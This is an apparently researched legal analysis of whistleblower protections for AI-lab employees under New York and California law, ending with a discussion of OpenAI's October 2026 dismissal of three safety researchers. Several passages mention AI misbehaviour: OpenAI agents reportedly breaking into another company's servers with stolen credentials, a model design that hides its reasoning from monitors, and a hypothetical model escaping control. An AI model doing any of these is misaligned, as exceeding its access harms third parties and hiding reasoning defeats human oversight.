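Lawmakers removed this section from the bill before Hochul signed it in December 2025, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* implies. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly attributes the removal to the March 2026 amendment. The law firm Davis Polk lists the absence of whistleblower protections among the notable differences between the final Act and SB 53.

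The removal had a limited effect on employees because section 740 already protects warnings about lawful but dangerous conduct and has no 100-casualty threshold. But they lost the right to go to the Attorney General without first notifying the company. The original section would also have forbidden developers to prevent these disclosures, which could have helped an employee bound by a strict confidentiality agreement.

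The RAISE Act will help employees indirectly by giving them more laws to cite. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and misleading statements, but it generally gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. An employee can't sue under the Act if her company breaks these rules. But the Act preserves existing rights, so she can sue under section 740 if the company fires her for reporting what she reasonably believes is a breach.

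The RAISE Act's new duties don't take effect until January 2027, so an employee should wait until then to rely on them. Cueto's claim failed partly because the orders she relied on had expired, and an employee who accuses her company of breaking the RAISE Act in December 2026 would likewise be citing a law that isn't in force. In the meantime, the employee could cite SB 53 or report the danger itself.

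The Act also requires a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee could use it, but section 740 would protect her only if she notified her employer first or an exception applied.

### Employees who work outside New York

Section 740 doesn't specify whether it covers people who work in other states. An employee at a California company's New York office has the strongest case for coverage, because she works in New York and loses her job there. It shouldn't matter that an executive in San Francisco decided to fire her.

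The statute lets an employee sue in the county where the retaliation happened, where she lives, or where the employer has its principal place of business. A researcher who works from home in New Jersey for a Manhattan company could argue that the last option would be of little use if only people who live or work in New York could sue. The company would answer that this provision only determines which county hears a case that the statute already covers.

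The company could also cite *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), in which a man who worked in Atlanta sued under New York's discrimination laws. His employer had decided in New York to fire him, but the state's highest court held that a nonresident had to show that the discrimination had an impact in New York. A judge might apply the same reasoning to section 740. The New Jersey researcher would have a better argument if she regularly worked in the Manhattan office. A researcher who lives and works in San Francisco would have a poor one, even if her company had an office in New York and the model she warned about had millions of users there.

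The RAISE Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, but this doesn't determine whether an employee who works elsewhere can use section 740. An employee in New York may also have difficulty using California's protections. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that the state's laws don't apply outside its borders. A risk evaluator in the New York office of a California developer should therefore plan to rely on section 740 and notify her supervisor before she contacts California's Attorney General.

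## Proving that the report caused the firing

Once an employee shows that her report was protected, the case usually depends on why the company fired her. The company will give its own reason, and sometimes both sides are partly right. A manager can resent a researcher's warning and also think her work is poor. A California statute sets out who must prove what in such a case. New York's statute leaves much of this to the courts, which haven't settled it.

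### California's two steps

Under section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code, an employee suing under section 1102.5 must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The employer can still win if it then proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for "legitimate, independent" reasons even if she had not made the report.

Suppose a company has to cut one of two engineers with similar records, and the manager picks the one whose safety warning annoyed him. The budget cut is real, but the warning contributed to the choice, so the fired engineer has met her burden. To win, the company must show it is highly probable that the manager would have picked her even without the warning.

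The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), requires the employer to prove that it would have fired the employee "anyway at that time", so a company that fired her in March can't rely on the fact that it would have laid her off in December.

### Why the older test was harder on employees

Section 1102.6 dates from 2003, but for almost twenty years some California courts overlooked it. They instead used a test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court discrimination case. Under that test, the employee first offers some evidence of a link between her report and the firing. The employer then offers evidence of a legitimate reason for firing her, and the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext.

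The California Supreme Court ended the confusion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022). Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's home improvement stores. By his account, his supervisor, Clarence Moore, ordered him in spring 2017 to tint slow-selling paint to shades that customers hadn't ordered. Lowe's would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained anonymously to PPG's ethics hotline twice and told Moore he refused to take part. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson.

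Lawson had also been missing his sales targets, and PPG had put him on a performance improvement plan that same spring. Some months later it fired him for failing to meet the plan's goals, on the recommendation of Moore and Moore's supervisor. A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson hadn't shown that the company's complaints about his performance were a pretext. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court which test applied.

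The court unanimously chose section 1102.6. Justice Kruger explained that under the older test, courts assume a firing has a single true reason, which the employee must expose. This doesn't work when the employer had several reasons. Under section 1102.6, an employee can accept that her employer was unhappy with her work and still meet her burden by showing that her report was another reason for the firing.

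PPG proposed keeping the older test for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. Kruger rejected this because an employee who first had to show a judge that retaliation was in effect the only factor might never get to show a jury that it was one factor. The court decided only which test applied, not whether PPG had retaliated.

Kruger agreed with PPG that an employee must prove retaliatory intent. In 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected such a requirement under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has a nearly identical test, in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. The difference could matter if a customer named in an engineer's report refuses to work with her and her manager, who bears her no ill will, reluctantly lets her go. Her report still led to the firing. Her lawyer could ask California's courts to follow *Murray*, since Kruger drew on decisions about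 the federal law. Until they do, the engineer needs evidence that someone at the company held the report against her.

### When the employer wins anyway

An employer with good documentation can win before trial. Sacramento County promoted Cynthia Vatalaro in 2015, subject to six months' probation. She complained that her work was below her new grade. Her supervisor later recommended ending the promotion because Vatalaro had been "insubordinate, disrespectful, and dishonest". The county did so. Vatalaro refused to return to her old grade and sued.

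In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that an employer must show that its legitimate reasons would have led to the same decision without the report. Showing that it had one legitimate reason isn't enough, because illegitimate reasons might have mattered more. The county did this largely with Vatalaro's own emails. When her supervisor asked for help, she answered, "Anytime you need another secretary, just let me know." She gave another email the subject line "Dear Fran", apparently after a former manager with a poor reputation. She didn't dispute any of this, and the court concluded that a reasonable jury would have to find it "highly probable" that the county would have ended the promotion anyway.

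The supervisor who recommended the decision was the person Vatalaro had been complaining to and about. That would normally be a reason to doubt the supervisor's account, but it mattered less here because Vatalaro had written the emails herself. Arguments over an AI launch can produce many blunt messages, and a company facing a lawsuit will search them for similar material. A forceful safety warning shouldn't count as insubordination, because the company would then be relying on the report itself rather than an "independent" reason, but sarcasm about a manager's scheduling might. A company might also cite misconduct with confidential documents, as OpenAI did in October 2026.

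In D'Andre Lampkin's case, the jury found that both sides had met their burdens. Lampkin, a Los Angeles County sheriff's deputy, had stopped a man he suspected of soliciting a prostitute. The man was a retired deputy who, by Lampkin's account, hinted at his connections in the department. Lampkin reported the encounter. He alleged that the man's friends then arranged to have Lampkin suspended, his home searched and his medical benefits taken away. In 2023, the jury found that Lampkin's protected activity was a factor in the department's actions, but that the department would have taken the same actions anyway for legitimate reasons.

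The jury awarded no damages, but the trial judge ordered the county to pay Lampkin $400,000 in legal fees and about $52,000 in costs. The California Court of Appeal reversed both awards in *Lampkin v. County of Los Angeles* (July 2025). Section 1102.5 allows fees to a plaintiff who brings a "successful action", and the court held that an action isn't successful if the plaintiff gets no relief. Another panel had already refused to grant such a plaintiff even a formal declaration in his favour in *Ververka v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2024). Lampkin may also have to pay the county's routine costs, according to *Costs, Employment, POOF!, Prevailing Party*, a post on the legal blog California Attorney's Fees.

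The California Court of Appeal rejected Lampkin's claim for attorney's fees, although he had a respectable argument. Under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), which forbids discrimination at work, an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages but may still have to pay the employee's lawyers. The state's Supreme Court allowed this in 2013, partly because employees usually can't tell before they sue whether their employer had a sufficient lawful reason. Whistleblowers face the same uncertainty, but the Court of Appeal reasoned that FEHA gave judges discretion over fees, while section 1102.6 is a complete set of rules with no such exception.

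The decision makes mixed-motive cases riskier for lawyers who get paid only if they win. An employee who complained about discrimination might reduce the risk by also suing under FEHA, but she would then have to show that her complaint was a "substantial" factor in the firing, not just a contributing one, and the employer wouldn't have to prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence.

### What "because" means in New York

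Section 740 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee "because" she did something the section protects. The New York State Senate's text also gives the employer a defence if it acted on "grounds other than" her exercise of those rights. Neither phrase directly addresses a firing that had two reasons. The word "because" doesn't settle the question, since California's Supreme Court had at least three possible meanings to choose from when it interpreted "because of" in FEHA. Section 740 also doesn't specify how convincingly the employer must prove its defence.

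Federal judges have read section 740 strictly. In *Klein v. Brookhaven Health Care Facility* (2024), Robert Klein claimed that his employer had fired him for reporting unsafe practices. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found too little evidence that his reports were a "but-for" cause of the firing, meaning that he would have kept his job without them. A but-for cause doesn't have to be the only cause, but the employee has to prove it, whereas in California the company must prove that it would have fired the employee anyway.

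Klein also argued that the employer's investigation of him had been unfair. The court replied that even if he was right, he hadn't connected its flaws to retaliation. Klein had no lawyer, the decision isn't binding precedent, and the court didn't discuss the defence of other grounds. Still, the decision is consistent with the general approach of federal courts in New York. In a 2023 order, the Second Circuit repeated that it uses *McDonnell Douglas* to review retaliation claims under state law. An employee who sues in federal court in New York may therefore have to prove pretext, which employees in California no longer have to do after *Lawson*.

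State trial judges have required less proof of causation, at least early in a case. In the New York Supreme Court's *Irrera v Bernstein Equity Partners, LLC* (2025), Justice Judy Kim applied the causation test from the state and city Human Rights Laws, which an employee can meet with evidence of close timing or of hostility. In *Hutchison v New York City Health & Hosps. Corp* (2025), a case under a similar statute for health care workers, Justice Katherine Levine looked for "some causal connection". She sent the case to trial and noted that a defendant in New York state court can't get summary judgment just by pointing to gaps in the employee's evidence. Klein lost in federal court because he hadn't produced enough evidence himself, so an employee with little evidence has a reason to prefer state court.

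The courts in Kim and Levine did not have to decide what a jury must find at trial. As of December 2026, no New York appellate court appears to have settled who bears the burden of proof when a firing had both a lawful and an unlawful reason. The employee's lawyer should prepare to prove but-for cause but also argue that the statute requires less.

### Evidence of the real reason

Timing is often the first evidence an employee has. BlackRock fired Hamdan Azhar a week after he reported a suspected conflict of interest, and the Supreme Court, New York County, treated the short gap as support for his claim. Courts have reached different results on longer gaps. Kim thought eight months was not enough on its own in *Irrera*, and cited an appeals court that had said the same of five months. Levine cited federal decisions that accepted gaps of seven or eight months.

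An employee can overcome a long gap between the report and the firing with other evidence. Kim let Edoardo Irrera's claim continue because he alleged that his boss had asked him to resign, then obstructed his work and fired him for not getting it done. She relied on a case in which the gap was almost three years. That employee had worked at a residence for 18 years before his report. His employer then put him on leave throughout an investigation and fired him when it ended. Pospis Law's *Jury's Verdict for Plaintiff on NYC Human Rights Law Retaliation Claim Upheld* (2025) describes a case under New York City's Human Rights Law in which a judge upheld a jury's verdict for an employee although the employer argued that the gap was too long.

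An employer may also have a reason to delay firing an employee who made a report. Pospis Law's *Court Revives Retaliation Claim Arising Out of Corroboration of Sexual Harassment* (2024) quotes a decision under which courts should consider this possibility. For example, an AI company might keep a researcher until it releases the model she worked on, because it needs her help or doesn't want her talking to reporters before the launch.

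An event between the report and the firing can weaken the inference, based on timing, that the report caused the firing. Kraft Heinz argued that its human resources investigation explained why it fired an employee who had complained. According to Mondaq, a federal appeals court responded that such an event "is not a talisman that makes all other evidence of causation disappear". The court applied a contributing-factor test like California's. In a 2025 railroad case with the same kind of test, the Second Circuit dropped its rule that timing alone can never get an employee to trial. These federal decisions don't bind California's courts, but they would help a California employee whose evidence is mostly about timing.

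**Earlier reviews** are most useful when the company says it fired the employee for poor performance. If a manager praised an evaluator's work in May and called it unacceptable in August, the company has to explain what changed. Good reviews are less useful when the company cites the employee's conduct. In *Vatalaro*, the court accepted that Vatalaro was a competent employee but considered this irrelevant, because the county had complained about her behaviour and not the quality of her work.

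**Knowledge of the report** is essential, because a manager can't punish an employee for a report he doesn't know about. BlackRock argued that the executive who signed off on Azhar's firing didn't know of his complaint. Justice Goetz let the claim continue anyway. Azhar had complained to a supervisor, Riaz Hakkim, who told Azhar of the decision and the reasons for it. Similar disputes are likely at AI companies, where a senior executive may approve dismissals on the advice of a manager who has read the safety complaints. If the manager recommended the firing because of the report, the employee would argue that the report contributed to it, even if the executive didn't know about the report.

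Employees who report anonymously need evidence that the company identified them. Lili Hutchison, a hospital laboratory worker, testified that her department head said in a meeting, "I know who put the complaint in", and then referred to her. She also testified that she overheard a supervisor tell an administrator that they had to stick together to get her. Remarks like these are evidence that managers knew who had complained and were hostile to her, though the hospital system can dispute at trial that anyone made them.

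**Shifting explanations** suggest that an employer is looking for a reason it can defend. Irrera alleged that his boss first called him a poor "cultural fit", and that the finance chief later cited a "different direction" and Irrera's lack of deals ready to close. The court didn't rely on the change, but a lawyer would show it to a jury. A company can look just as bad if it gives no explanation. One New York employee said his employer had fired him for cooperating with the Attorney General's investigation of Governor Andrew Cuomo. According to Pospis Law, an appeals court revived his case partly because he alleged that the employer had rushed its investigation of him, punished him harshly and resisted justifying its decision.

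**Comparable staff** are colleagues with similar records who made no report. If four engineers missed the same deadline and the company fired only the one who had complained, it will have trouble blaming the deadline. Richard Green had such evidence against Ralee, which kept some less experienced inspectors when it dismissed him. The comparison can also help the employer. Pospis Law's *Citing Other Employees' Contemporaneous Termination, 2nd Dept. Upholds Dismissal of Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes a New York discrimination case in which the court weighed the company's dismissal of other employees at the same time against the plaintiff. A whistleblower fired in a large layoff therefore needs to find out how the company chose whom to dismiss.

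### One firing under both states' rules

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company emails her manager that the company is lying when it tells customers an outside laboratory has tested its model. Assume the email is a protected report in both states, and the company later fires her, citing poor performance. The table gives two versions of the events, with days counted from her email.

| Day | First version | Second version |
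|---|---|---|
| 60 days before | Her manager praises her work in a written review | The same |
| 10 days before | Nothing happens | After she misses two deadlines, the company puts her on a written performance plan, with a final review on day 190 |
| Day 0 | She sends the email | The same |
| Day 20 | Her manager criticises her work for the first time | Her manager records a third missed deadline under the plan |
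| Day 45 | The company fires her | She is still working under the plan |
| Day 200 | | The company fires her for failing the plan |

In the first version, she has a strong case in California. The earlier praise, the criticism that began only after her email and the short gap before the firing would let a jury find that the email was a contributing factor. Her manager knew about the email because he received it. If she also sued under section 98.6, she could argue for its 90-day presumption of retaliation. The company would then have to prove that it was highly likely to have fired her on day 45 anyway, and its evidence would be 25 days of criticism from the person she had complained to. It would need evidence she can't deny, like Vatalaro's emails.

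The same facts should get her to trial in New York, at least in state court, but she could lose there on findings that would win her case in California. Suppose the jury believes that her manager resented the email and that her work had got worse. It thinks the company would probably have fired her on day 45 anyway, but is far from sure. She wins in California, because the same-decision defence requires more than "probably". She loses in New York if the judge requires but-for cause, because she hasn't shown that she would have kept her job without the email.

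The second version is much better for the company. It had recorded its concerns and set the date of the final review before she sent the email, so neither can be a response to it. The 200-day gap is too long to prove much by itself or to trigger the 90-day presumption. In California, she would need other evidence that the email contributed to the firing. She might show that her manager made the plan's targets harder after day 0, or that colleagues who failed similar plans kept their jobs.

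Even then, the company would have a good same-decision defence if the plan measured something objective, such as missed deadlines. The defence would be weaker if she failed because her manager gave her low scores for judgement or attitude. She could argue that those scores were part of the retaliation, and so not an independent reason to fire her. Lawson was in a similar position, because Moore kept scoring him after the complaints. But Lawson had also missed sales targets, which didn't depend on Moore's opinion.

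In New York, the result could depend partly on where she sued. A Manhattan judge has to follow the appeals court that found a five-month gap insufficient without other evidence. A Brooklyn judge is bound by a different appeals court and might conclude, as in Levine, that a gap of seven or eight months can be enough. In either court, the plan would make but-for cause hard to prove, because the company was already considering her performance before she reported anything.

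A jury might decide that the email contributed to the firing but that she would have failed the plan and lost her job on day 200 anyway. If a California jury were sure enough of this to accept the same-decision defence, she, like Lampkin, would recover no damages or legal fees and might have to pay the company's costs.

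## Confidential information and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Safety staff at AI companies work with test results, model designs and internal messages that their employers keep secret. An employee who warns of a danger will often reveal some of this material, and the company can then say it fired her for breaching confidentiality rather than for the warning. OpenAI gave this kind of reason when it dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around October 1, 2026.

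### How an employer uses a breach of confidentiality

Suppose an evaluator tells California's Attorney General that her company concealed an incident the law required it to report. She attaches an internal test report and sends a copy to a friend at a research group. The company fires her, and she sues under section 1102.5.

The company will point out that her message to the friend isn't a protected report, because research groups aren't among the recipients the section lists. It may argue that her message to the Attorney General falls within the section's exception for trade secrets because of the attachment. It can then raise the same-decision defence, arguing that it would have fired anyone who sent that document to an outsider, and it may also sue her.

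The same-decision defence is likely to cause her the most trouble. The company can use server logs to prove that she sent the document, and companies do dismiss people for leaks that have nothing to do with safety. Her best evidence would be a colleague who shared similar material and kept his job. She could also ask why the company searched her files. If it searched them only because she had complained, she can argue that without the complaint it would never have found the leak and so would not have fired her.

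Sometimes the company learns that an employee breached confidentiality only after firing them. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a secretary who feared she would lose her job because of her age had copied confidential financial papers to protect herself. Her employer, a newspaper, found out when its lawyers questioned her in the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the discovery limited what she could recover but didn't defeat her discrimination claim, since the newspaper couldn't have fired her for something it didn't know. The California Supreme Court took a similar approach to the state's discrimination law in 2014.

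### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

Almost every AI researcher signs a confidentiality agreement, but parts of it may be unenforceable. Under section 1102.5, the agreement can't stop a researcher from reporting suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to the right people inside the company. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to prevent the reports it protects.

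A federal rule, Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a form for witnesses in internal investigations, although the SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of it. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, which they said required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

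California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, is unusual because it doesn't limit whom an employee can tell. An employer can't require her, as a condition of her job, to sign away the right to disclose "unlawful acts in the workplace", including any conduct she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. She could therefore tell a reporter about harassment by her manager, but it is less clear that she could disclose an illegal chatbot. The company would argue that "in the workplace" refers to how it treats its staff, and the Act lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts in the workplace.

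A company can generally forbid staff to give its secrets to journalists or outside researchers, even if the secret is that a lawful product is dangerous. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors after they told a newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the auditors because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists who can receive a protected report, and reporters aren't on the list. The main California statutes also list who can receive protected reports.

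### Trade secrets given to officials and lawyers

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers some immunity. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person isn't liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, so the public can't read it. If she sues for retaliation, she can share the secret with her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity.

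The evaluator's message to the Attorney General would probably qualify. Her message to the friend would not, and the company could use it to question whether she sent the report to the Attorney General "solely" to expose lawbreaking.

The federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law, whereas SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law. A covered employee who sends the Attorney General a model's design to explain such a danger may have a good claim if the company fires her, but lack immunity if it sues her for revealing the design. She would argue that a state law entitling her to make the report also bars the company from suing her over it. It would be safer to describe the danger without revealing the design, and to mention any law she reasonably suspects the company is breaking.

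The immunity also doesn't prevent an employer from firing anyone, so a fired employee still needs a whistleblower statute to challenge the dismissal. By its wording, the immunity covers trade-secret law but not breach of contract, and it doesn't excuse unlawful access, such as logging in to a manager's account with a stolen password.

Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts or in a policy those contracts refer to. An employer that doesn't can still sue the employee under the federal Act, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her.

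An employee may have to fight a lawsuit before whistleblower protection helps her. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued a manager who had taken its documents. He said he had given them to his lawyer to expose unlawful practices. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the complaint didn't show what he had taken or whether he had used it for anything else. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

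### When an employee has copied documents

Courts are more forgiving of an employee who keeps a document she needed for her work than of one who goes looking for evidence. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court listed factors for judges to weigh, including how the employee got the documents, whom she gave them to and why, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking the company's rules.

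O'Day, an employee of McDonnell Douglas Helicopter, searched his supervisor's office after hours, copied confidential personnel papers and showed them to a colleague. The Ninth Circuit held in 1996 that discrimination law didn't protect this. In 2011 the same court ruled for General Dynamics, a defence contractor, on its counterclaim against Mary Cafasso, who had copied almost eleven gigabytes of the company's files and said she needed them to expose a fraud on the government. The court thought there might be a public-policy exception to confidentiality agreements, but that it wouldn't cover copying on such a scale without an explanation of why each kind of document was necessary.

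Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, a bank in San Diego, had more success. He gave federal regulators information about conduct he thought was illegal, and the bank sued him for taking confidential documents. In 2017, a federal judge let him argue that public policy excused much of what he had done, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own suit against the bank.

An engineer who has found a damning test result could avoid most of these risks by recording its title, date and location rather than copying it. A regulator can subpoena the document, and her lawyer can demand it once a suit begins. She may need a copy if she has good reason to think the company will destroy the document, but giving one file to a lawyer is much easier to defend than sending a whole folder to a personal account.

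A counterclaim puts pressure on a former employee even if the company has lost no money, because she must hand over her own messages and pay lawyers to defend against it. But a judge can order the company to pay her legal fees if it brought a trade-secret claim in bad faith, and California's anti-SLAPP law allows early dismissal of weak claims that target a person for petitioning the government. She could also argue that a baseless counterclaim is itself retaliation.

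### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. All three were concerned with monitorability, or how well people can check what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

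The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarised the first accounts, which said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Those accounts didn't name the organisation or describe the information.

On September 1, the news site The Information published an article about the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. The design reportedly improved the model's performance but hid more of its reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), relying on the Journal, reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began an investigation. In September, its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones,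 then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected that they had passed details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that OpenAI found they had set their messages to him to disappear.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for how they handled information. It first said that they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". On October 9, it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI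 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three researchers for their AI safety work and denied any retaliation. A spokesperson cited a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI didn't say which policies the researchers had allegedly broken or what information was involved. Employers often keep such details private, partly because publishing them could repeat the leak or lead to a defamation claim.

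**The researchers' account** is in a four-page letter of October 8 to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for The Information. They say the article damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree to limits on models that nobody can monitor. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

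Each of them answers a different accusation. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

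Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked him to explain by November 13 what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. As of December 2026, no lawsuit, agency complaint or settlement over the dismissals had been reported, and no court or agency had decided between the two accounts.

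### Analysis: the claim the three could bring

To claim retaliation, each of the three dismissed employees would first need to have made a report that the law protects, and no such report has become public. Whether they made one matters more than whether OpenAI was right about the leak. If OpenAI fired Korbak only for talking to METR, and talking to METR was his job, the firing was unfair but not necessarily illegal.

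**An earlier internal report** is the most promising basis for a claim. All three have a good argument that they were covered employees under SB 53. Korbak had studied why monitorability fell in models like Astra, Balesni had tested models for misalignment, and Wang had helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. If one of them told a manager that a particular model could escape control and kill more than fifty people, SB 53 might protect that warning. A general argument for industry-wide limits would probably not be specific enough.

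Korbak or Balesni could also have a claim arising from the Hugging Face investigation if he had written to a manager that OpenAI's agents had entered another company's servers with stolen credentials. Section 1102.5 could protect that report if he thought at the time that it described a possible computer crime, even though OpenAI already knew about the incident. The attack began on July 10, 83 days before October 1, so a section 98.6 claim over any such report could fall within the 90-day presumption of retaliation. But OpenAI had commissioned the inquiry and invited METR to examine the incident, so it would argue that it had no reason to punish him for findings it had requested. He would need evidence that he had reported something OpenAI didn't want to hear.

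According to Constantin, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. A warning like that would be a much better starting point for a retaliation claim, but nothing in the public accounts connects it to Wang, Korbak or Balesni.

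Their public statements are less useful for a retaliation claim. In September all three posted on X about safety or in favour of slowing AI development, but neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects statements to the public. OpenAI could also note that 394 of its employees had signed a petition for "pacing" the frontier. If nearly all of them kept their jobs, it is hard to argue that the company fired people for that opinion.

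The outside recipients are a serious weakness because neither METR nor Redwood Research fits the lists in section 1102.5 and SB 53. Korbak could argue that METR was in effect part of OpenAI's own investigation. He could point to Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. But section 1102.5 refers to "another employee" with authority to investigate, and a court would have to stretch those words to include a nonprofit that OpenAI had chosen for its independence. The argument wouldn't work for chats with Greenblatt.

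The legal position would be different if OpenAI had feared that Korbak and Balesni would talk to the state, because section 1102.5 also covers disclosures that an employer expects. California served its subpoena over the break-in in the same month as the phone checks, and the two were obvious witnesses. But nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI had this fear, and its reported suspicion was about an outside researcher and a news article.

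**The same-decision defence** would matter only if one of the fired employees proved that a protected report contributed to the firing. OpenAI could point out that it investigated before it acted, and that the article gave it a reason, unrelated to any complaint, to look for a leak. It could also argue that people who discuss secret designs in disappearing messages are hiding something.

The disappearing messages could also be a problem for OpenAI, because many people use the setting for privacy and the company may be unable to prove what the messages said if they are gone. Korbak and Balesni would ask whether colleagues who spoke to outside researchers in the same way kept their jobs. They could also call as witnesses the managers who supposedly approved of their work. If OpenAI had no written rule on such contacts until after the investigation, its claim that they broke "clear policies"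 would look weak.

A lawyer for the researchers shouldn't rely too heavily on the apparent shift in OpenAI's explanations, from mishandled information to a breach of trust and a pattern of misconduct. The first statement mentioned both "accessing" and "handling" information, which fits what Wang says she heard about the email as well as the accusations against the two men, so the company may have described three different cases in one sentence. The lack of written reasons is a better point for the researchers, because it leaves OpenAI to prove later what its decision-makers thought at the time.

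Wang's case would need separate treatment because, if her account is right, she had permission for the access, asked the company to end it and reported her own mistake. A jury might doubt that OpenAI would normally fire someone for that. But the doubt would help her only if she had also made a protected report that could have been the real reason for her firing.

The phone checks raise a side issue under section 980 of the Labor Code, which restricts employers from demanding access to an employee's personal accounts and defines "social media" broadly enough to include text messages. OpenAI's obvious defense is the exception that lets an employer ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. That exception applies more clearly when an employee hands over particular messages than when a security officer asks her to open the app in front of him.

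### The firing of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive OpenAI fired in January 2026, led its product policy team, which set rules for how people could use its products. She had opposed a plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT and raised concerns about whether the company could keep it from children. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false", according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station.

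The researchers dismissed in October acknowledge some of the contacts or access in question but argue that these were permitted. Beiermeister denies that she did what she was accused of, so a court would look closely at how the accusation arose. If the coworker complained before Beiermeister objected to the erotica plan, OpenAI would have evidence of an independent reason to fire her, and it could add that the law required it to take a discrimination complaint seriously. If someone who resented her objections went looking for complaints afterwards, the accusation would support her case.

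She too would need to have made a protected report. SB 53 wouldn't help, because exposing teenagers to sexual material isn't a catastrophic risk under its definition. Section 1102.5 might help if she told a superior that the launch would break a law on child sexual abuse material or on protecting minors online, and reasonably believed it. Because the product hadn't launched, OpenAI could reply that she had predicted a violation, not disclosed one. Her claim would be stronger if she had also reported that the company's existing safeguards were already letting illegal material through.

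## Deadlines, arbitration and what a win pays

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026. If she wants California's Labor Commissioner to investigate, she has to complain by January 2027. Under section 1102.5, she probably has the same deadline to sue for a civil penalty, and she should have three years to sue for lost pay. She should have two years to bring a public-policy tort claim. A fired employee also has to choose where to bring her claim, unless an arbitration clause in her contract already determines where.

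### How long an employee has

| Claim or complaint | Time limit, normally counted from the firing |
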